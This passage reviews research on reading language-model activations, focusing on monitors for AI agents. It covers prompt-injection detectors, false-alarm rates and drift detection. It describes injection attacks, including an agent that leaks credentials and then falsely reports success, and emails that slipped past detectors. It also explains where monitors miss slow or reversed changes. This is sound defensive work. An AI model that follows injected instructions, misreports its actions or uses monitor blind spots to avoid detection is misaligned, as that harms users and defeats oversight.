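A language model writing a story may also encode what kind of event will happen next, even though it has no target squares. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 stories with four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model marked 23,355 events in the stories and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them. An event could have more than one label. In a check on 30 stories, most of the human annotators accepted 92 percent of the events.

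At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the events to come. Jung and colleagues scored them by *average precision*, which summarises precision at every possible threshold. A predictor with no information scores about as high as the label is common. The scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels, were:

| Model | Frequency of the labels | Better of two text baselines | Activations |
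|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Two text baselines used an embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector. One embedded the whole story so far, and the other averaged the vectors of the story's parts. Another baseline used only the recent text and did better than both for three of the models, but still did worse than the activations.

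In every model, the probes beat label frequency for at least four events ahead, but they clearly beat both text baselines only for the next event. The longer range may reflect the subject of the story more than any plan for it. For example, anyone who has read the opening of a story about a failing marriage could predict that it will probably contain many changes between characters. The advantage for the next event is better evidence that the activations hold information the text baselines miss, although a stronger text baseline might match the probes.

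The labels are also much coarser than the Sokoban directions. Predicting a change between characters doesn't reveal whether they will quarrel or marry. The probes recover a category of future change, but it is unclear whether the model has settled on a particular change within that category.

Jung and colleagues then added the direction for "between characters" to OLMo's activations, or subtracted it, from the end of the prompt through the whole story. At the higher strengths, the share of such events rose or fell as intended, but the writing got somewhat worse. The same approach did not work in Gemma, where the probes had done best. Even in OLMo, changing the activations throughout the story might simply have made the model write more or less about relationships. Editing the activations at the end of one event, and checking whether only the next event changes, would test lookahead more directly.

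### Equal probe scores and unequal success

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that directly use distances between activation vectors. One network turns an image of the scene into a vector, and a second predicts how an action would change that vector. The planner tries many sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted final vector is closest to the vector for an image of the goal. In the main task, the planner has to push a block into position.

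They trained versions of this model that differed only in their extra training signals, then used linear probes to try to recover the positions in the scene and the action. R² is the share of the variation that a probe predicts correctly. The last column gives the correlation between the planner's ranking of random action sequences and their ranking by true distance from the goal, where 1 is perfect agreement.

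| Extra training signal | State (R²) | Action (R²) | Task success | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.86 | 49.3% | 0.28 |
| Action between two successive states | 0.89 | 0.88 | 64.0% | 0.42 |
| That action, and the next action towards a goal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 92.7% | 0.41 |
| Both actions, with reward and value estimates | 0.89 | 0.88 | 71.3% | 0.41 |

The probe scores barely differ, while success ranges from 49 to 93 percent. This can happen because a probe can rescale each coordinate of the vector, while the planner's distance uses the coordinates at their existing scale. Suppose one coordinate is 10 times the agent's position and another is the block's position. A linear probe recovers both positions perfectly. One plan leaves the block in the right place and the agent 1 unit away, so its vector is 10 from the goal vector. Another leaves the agent in the right place and the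 block 3 units away, so its vector is only 3 from the goal vector. The planner chooses the second plan, which is worse.

The ranking scores support this explanation only in part. They rise once the model has to predict actions, but they are the same for the versions that succeed 64 and 93 percent of the time, so something else must account for the last 29 points. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The gap is largest after one pass through the data. After ten passes, the best version reached 98.7 percent, compared with a published 96 percent for the model without extra signals.

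Wang and colleagues also measured the correlation between the size of each action and the step length. Without extra signals, the correlation was close to zero (−0.03), although a probe could recover the action itself with an R² of 0.86. With both action signals, the correlation rose to 0.43.

The action probe takes two successive vectors as its input. If the agent's position is 3 in the first vector and 5 in the second, a linear probe can subtract the first from the second and output a move of 2. Neither vector has to contain the move, so one would expect a high score from any network that encodes positions accurately and in the same way at each step. A high score shows that the change is easy to compute from the network's states, but not that the network has computed it.

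The score also doesn't show that the network encodes the action it is about to take, because the second vector comes from an image taken after the action. A probe trained to decode the action from the first vector alone would test for that, and one trained on the second vector alone would test for a record of the latest change. Both would need a baseline that is given the true state of the scene, because in recorded demonstrations the positions of the agent and the block may already reveal which way the agent is likely to push.

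## Monitoring agents by what has changed

An AI agent built on a language model uses tools to read emails, edit files, run code and make payments, sometimes for hundreds of steps without supervision. Companies that run agents therefore often add a *monitor*, a program that checks each step and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. The monitor could check the current state, such as where files are or what task the agent is working on, or it could check what has just changed. There are four arguments for checking changes: a harmful event may leave no trace in the final state, a change happens at a particular time, which helps identify its cause, a model may not encode the full state until someone asks for it, and a monitor can detect an intended change before it happens.

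### A file copied and the copy deleted

Suppose an agent copies a customer list to a public folder, a stranger downloads it, and the agent deletes the copy. The folder ends as it began, so comparing its initial and final states shows no difference. A monitor that checks every change would detect both the harmful copying and the later deletion.

The agent's own report can be just as uninformative. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that looks up notes in its memory, one of which contains an attacker's payment address. The agent leaks the user's credentials and then reports a successful booking.

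One objection is that the trace is missing only from a narrow description of the state. A full description would include the list on the stranger's computer, although the monitor usually can't inspect that computer. A more practical objection is that copying and deleting are both tool calls, so an ordinary log already shows them. The example is a good reason to check every step instead of only the outcome, but it isn't yet a reason to look at activations. Activations might help where the log is ambiguous. For example, copying the list is harmless if the user asked for it, and the log may not show whose instruction the agent was following.

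### When it changed and why

If a state has been wrong for 300 steps, reading it now gives no clue about what went wrong. A change happens at a particular step, so an investigator knows where to start. (Reading the state at every step would also show when it first went wrong.)

Knowing the time is often not enough to find the cause. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work on explaining failures after the fact, which identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time but the responsible step only 14.2 percent of the time. In the airline example, the agent retrieved five memories at the same point, so the time can't be used to tell which one caused the leak. Pan and colleagues found the cause by neutralizing one memory at a time and rerunning the rest of the task. The leak stopped only when they neutralized a routine-looking note. The memory that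 looked most suspicious by its unlikely wording, its relevance and the attention it attracted was harmless. This method takes one rerun per memory, which is too slow for live use, so they do the reruns in advance and train a model to predict the results.

A monitor also needs information about the user's task to evaluate a change, because deleting a file may be right in one run and wrong in another. For this reason, *DriftNet* (2026), a detector that locates the step where the agent started following an attacker's instructions, uses the whole sequence of actions.

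### A state that appears on request

In the box texts, language models seemed to work out a box's contents only when asked. A probe for the full state midway through an agent's run might therefore find nothing, even if the agent would answer correctly. Marks on recent events may be easier to detect.

However, a monitor can give a copy of the model the same text with a question added and read the copy's activations without disturbing the agent. Marks on events can also mislead a monitor, because a model can register the latest event correctly and still get the resulting state wrong, as in the file-lock task.

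### Before it happens

A monitor that could detect that an agent intends to make a payment could block it, whereas an alarm after the payment may be too late. This is plausible, since probes can read upcoming box pushes from a network that plays Sokoban. But that network also represented pushes it never made, so a monitor that treated each one as a decision would raise false alarms. Language-model agents pose a further difficulty, because a probe applied just before the agent acts may pick up what the agent has just read rather than what it is about to do.

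### Subtracting two readings of the task

Most of the evidence on agents concerns *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email, a web page or another text that the agent will read. If the agent follows them, it is working for the wrong person. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, tried to detect this with activation deltas. Their detector, TaskTracker, works in four steps:

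1. The model reads the user's task, such as a request to summarize a page, inside a template that ends "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". TaskTracker records the activations at the last token.
2. The model reads the same template again, this time with the page included, and TaskTracker records the activations at the last token again.
3. TaskTracker subtracts the first activation vector from the second.
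4. A linear probe classifies the difference as clean or as containing an injected instruction.

The researchers built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting an extra instruction into some of the paragraphs. The inserted instructions in the training examples were harmless ones, such as trivia questions. Those in the test examples were of kinds absent from the probe's training data, including programming tasks, malicious requests and *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The researchers tested six models, with up to 70 billion parameters. AUROC was between 0.994 and 0.999 at the best layer tested, but only 0.62 to 0.83 at the earliest.

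A probe could reach such scores by detecting an abrupt change of topic, or any question at all. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested this with injected instructions that asked a question about the paragraph's own topic, and clean paragraphs that contained similar questions as part of the text, such as "you may be wondering". On the smallest model, probes at two early layers did little better than chance (AUROC 0.62 and 0.58), but from the middle layer on, AUROC was at least 0.989. The later layers therefore distinguish an instruction from a mention of a similar question. On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, several languages and code, AUROC was 0.934, or 0.989 after retraining.

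These results don't show that the model itself represents the arrival of a new instruction. Each vector is a reading of a *state*, namely the task as the model has it at that point, and the subtraction happens outside the model. If a is the first vector, b the second and w the probe's weights, the score before adding a constant is

w · (b − a) = w · b − w · a

The last term corrects for the user's task, which varies between users. As with the planners' action probe, neither vector has to contain the difference. A probe on b alone would show how much the subtraction adds. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the deltas capture the meaning of the tasks or more superficial features of the text.

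They also trained a small network to turn the activations into a distance from the user's task. When they fed in a page word by word, the distance rose as the injected instruction began and kept growing as the model read more of it. The distances were about the same whether or not the model later obeyed the instruction. But when the user's prompt told one model more forcefully to ignore any instructions in a text, the average distance fell from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as for clean text. The distance seems to reflect what the model treats as a request more than whether it will comply.

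### From single pages to agents

TaskTracker was less accurate in later tests. In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method on encyclopedia and news articles. TaskTracker classified 96 percent of texts correctly when they resembled the training data and 89 to 95 percent when they did not.

The closest test to an agent in use comes from a public challenge in which participants wrote emails intended to make a simulated email assistant send a message without the user's permission. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran the detectors on every email that had triggered the sending tool (25,323 in the first phase and 3,688 in the second). They measured false alarms separately on 1,000 real emails from Enron.

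| Model that TaskTracker read | Attacks detected, phase 1 | Attacks detected, phase 2 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 14B | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% | not reported |
| Phi-4 14B | 88.1% | 99.8% | 5.7% |

The detection and false-alarm rates may come from different thresholds, so a row may not describe a single operating point. Two versions of a commercial text classifier detected only 60 and 68 percent of the phase 1 attacks. A language model asked to judge the emails detected 99.4 percent, with false alarms on 5.0 percent of the Enron emails. Reading activations was therefore not clearly better than having a language model read the text, though it took less compute. Some participants got emails past TaskTracker, so these rates may not hold against a determined attacker.

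The assistant had to read a few emails and make at most one tool call. Many newer studies use AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. *AgentDyn* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's tasks take only three steps on average. These tasks therefore provide little evidence about runs of several hundred steps.

### An attack and its harmless twin

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, probed the hidden states of AgentDojo agents without subtracting anything from them. They trained a linear probe to detect, just before the agent replied, whether the latest tool output contained an injected instruction. This label describes an event in the input, regardless of what the agent does next. When the applications, attacks and agent instructions were all absent from the training data,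 the probe achieved AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 at the best layers of eight models.

Much of that accuracy may have little to do with injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tried to match such scores using seven numbers about the conversation, such as how many messages it contained and how long the latest tool output was. This baseline used no data from inside the model and had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. An earlier study of a single computer-use agent had found the same problem, and *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposed controls that compare attacked and clean runs at the same step.

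Kale and Vishwanath built such controls for six models. Each attack had a *clean twin*, the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a *look-alike*, in which a harmless notice had the same formatting as the attack. The ordinary probes flagged a median of 80 percent of the twins and 98 percent of the look-alikes. Adding examples of both kinds to the training data and using a slightly different linear classifier reduced these figures to 17 and 11 percent, with most of the improvement coming from the added data.

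This is an argument for deltas, because both of TaskTracker's readings include the same conversation, and subtracting one from the other tends to cancel what they share. But the second reading also includes extra text, so a delta probe's training data also needs harmless texts of similar length and format.

The text alone may also be enough. A simple classifier based on word counts, trained on the improved data, distinguished attacks from their twins at least as well as the probe did. The probe's main advantage was a threshold that carried over better to new applications, where the probe flagged 82 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the text classifier flagged 38 percent. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set the thresholds on harmless traffic from the new application, the text classifier flagged 87 percent and the probe 74 percent.

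### Has the agent read it, or will it obey?

For someone who wants to stop a harmful action, the important question is whether the agent will follow the injected instruction. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five detectors on 2,000 attacks for each of two models and separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it did not. These are the AUROCs against the same 1,000 harmless prompts:

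| What the detector reads | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure to an injection (Dong and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Outside text treated like a system message | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attack-related words that the activations favour | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
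| Injected text, read at the final token | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The detector in the last row is excellent at finding attacks that fail and much worse at finding those that succeed. The attention detector shows the opposite pattern, which makes sense if a model has to draw on the attacker's text to follow it. Of the methods here, the attention detector comes closest to reading an intended action. Differences in wording could explain part of the gap, because the researchers had reworked some of the successful attacks until they succeeded. The tests also used single prompts, not full agent runs. For full runs, *AgentDrift* (2026) provides 12,536 records of agents' actions with labels for each step, and separately scores how often a detector flags attacks that failed.

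A model can register an attack and still act on it. Gupta and Tembey cite a result from Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47 percent of those turns, the model's written reasoning identified the risk, but the model took no defensive action. An exposure alarm can still be useful. When Dong and colleagues used it to insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B in difficult AgentDojo settings fell from 47.2 to 2.9 percent.

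### Five false alarms in 500 steps

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step raises 5 false alarms on average in a run of 500 harmless steps. If the errors are independent, 99.3 percent of such runs set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). To bring that down to 5 percent of runs, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01 percent. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a detector that checks generated text for invented facts. With about 120 tokens per document, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per document requires a rate of roughly 0.01 percent per token.

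Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured the effect on short tasks, using detectors that read text instead of activations. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks, so all 339 outputs were harmless. Two of the detectors each flagged about 30 percent of the outputs, which would have stopped 60 percent of the tasks with one detector and 69 percent with the other. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, independent errors would stop about 1 − 0.7³·⁵ = 71 percent of tasks. The measured figures are lower, probably because tasks vary in length and false alarms cluster in some of them.

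One of the flagged outputs was the message "Password updated", in a task where the user had asked for a new password. Any monitor that looks for changes will face false alarms like this, because an agent's job is to change things and nearly all its changes are legitimate.

False alarms do less harm if an alarm only triggers a second check, for example by another language model that reads the conversation. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much checking this would require for a million tool outputs, 1 percent of them attacks, at the probes' default threshold. The ordinary probes would send a median of 315,000 outputs to the second check, and the improved ones 74,000. At one second each, those checks would take 88 hours and 21 hours.

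### Forty small steps

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an agent's activations move more than 1.0 in a single step. If the activations move 0.1 per step in the same direction, the alarm never goes off, but after 40 steps they are 4.0 from where they started. Comparing the activations at each step with the starting point catches this at step 11, when the distance first exceeds 1.0.

Comparing activations with their starting point can cause false alarms on long runs. If the 40 steps pointed in unrelated directions, the distance would typically be only √40 × 0.1 = 0.63, too small to trigger an alarm. After 400 such steps, it would be about 2.0, and random drift alone would trigger one. On long runs, the threshold therefore has to rise with the number of steps, or the monitor has to follow one meaningful direction. A monitor that checks the distance only at the end also misses changes that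 are later reversed. If the activations move 1.5 away and then 1.5 back, the final distance is zero, as with the copied file.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) falls between the two. At each step it adds the latest reading minus a small allowance to a running total, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. If each reading is 0.1 in the direction of interest and the allowance is 0.05, the total grows by 0.05 per step and reaches 1.0 at step 20. Readings that average zero tend to pull the total back down. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* applies CUSUM to how surprising each step of an agent's run is, compared with healthy runs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off in all such methods: a higher threshold for raising an alarm gives fewer false alarms but slower detection of real changes.

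Studies of drift in language models often use a fixed reference. *SPASM* (2026) asks a simulated client the same questions at set points in a conversation and measures how far the text of its answers has moved from the answers it gave before the conversation began. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) instead projects activations onto a direction that distinguishes a model's usual assistant character from other roles. In three models, the projection often fell during long conversations about therapy and philosophy but stayed generally stable in conversations about coding.

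Agents that write code can still drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested how well models kept their usual identity and tone in long coding sessions, including one of 9,643 steps. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the earlier history with a summary did not reliably undo the drift. The two studies measure different things over very different lengths, so they don't necessarily conflict. But the forty equal steps are clearly an idealization, and a monitor also has to handle drift that starts suddenly.

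The starting point can also be wrong. In a simulated stock-trading task from *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but they often adopted the drift when they took over a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted. A monitor that took its reference at the handover would detect nothing unusual. It would need a reference from a run known to be sound, or a probe that reads the agent's current goal directly.

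### What each reading can catch

In the table, "agent" means the evidence comes from simulated agents, "chat" means it comes from conversations or single prompts, and "toy" means it comes from networks that play games. "Reasoned" means the entry follows from the definition or the arithmetic, without experimental support here.

| Reading | Sudden change | Slow drift | Lasting condition | Intended action |
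|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the previous step | weakly (toy: Cao and colleagues, AUROC 0.68 to 0.75) | no (reasoned) | only its onset (reasoned) | no (reasoned) |
| Difference from a fixed starting point | yes, unless it reverses before the reading (agent: TaskTracker) | yes, if the start was sound (reasoned) | yes, if it began after the start (reasoned) | no (chat: TaskTracker's distances) |
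| Probe for an event just read | yes (agent: Dong and colleagues) | no (reasoned) | no (reasoned) | partly (chat: Gupta and Tembey) |
| Probe for the current state | yes, by comparing two readings (reasoned) | yes (chat: *The Assistant Axis*) | yes (toy: Othello boards) | no (reasoned) |
| Probe for a coming action | no (reasoned) | no (reasoned) | no (reasoned) | yes (toy: Sokoban pushes) |

Only two cells are based on evidence from agents. In both, the sudden change is the arrival of an injected instruction, not a harmful action such as copying a file. The positive results for lasting conditions and upcoming actions come from toy board-game models, where researchers have an exact record of the state and every move.
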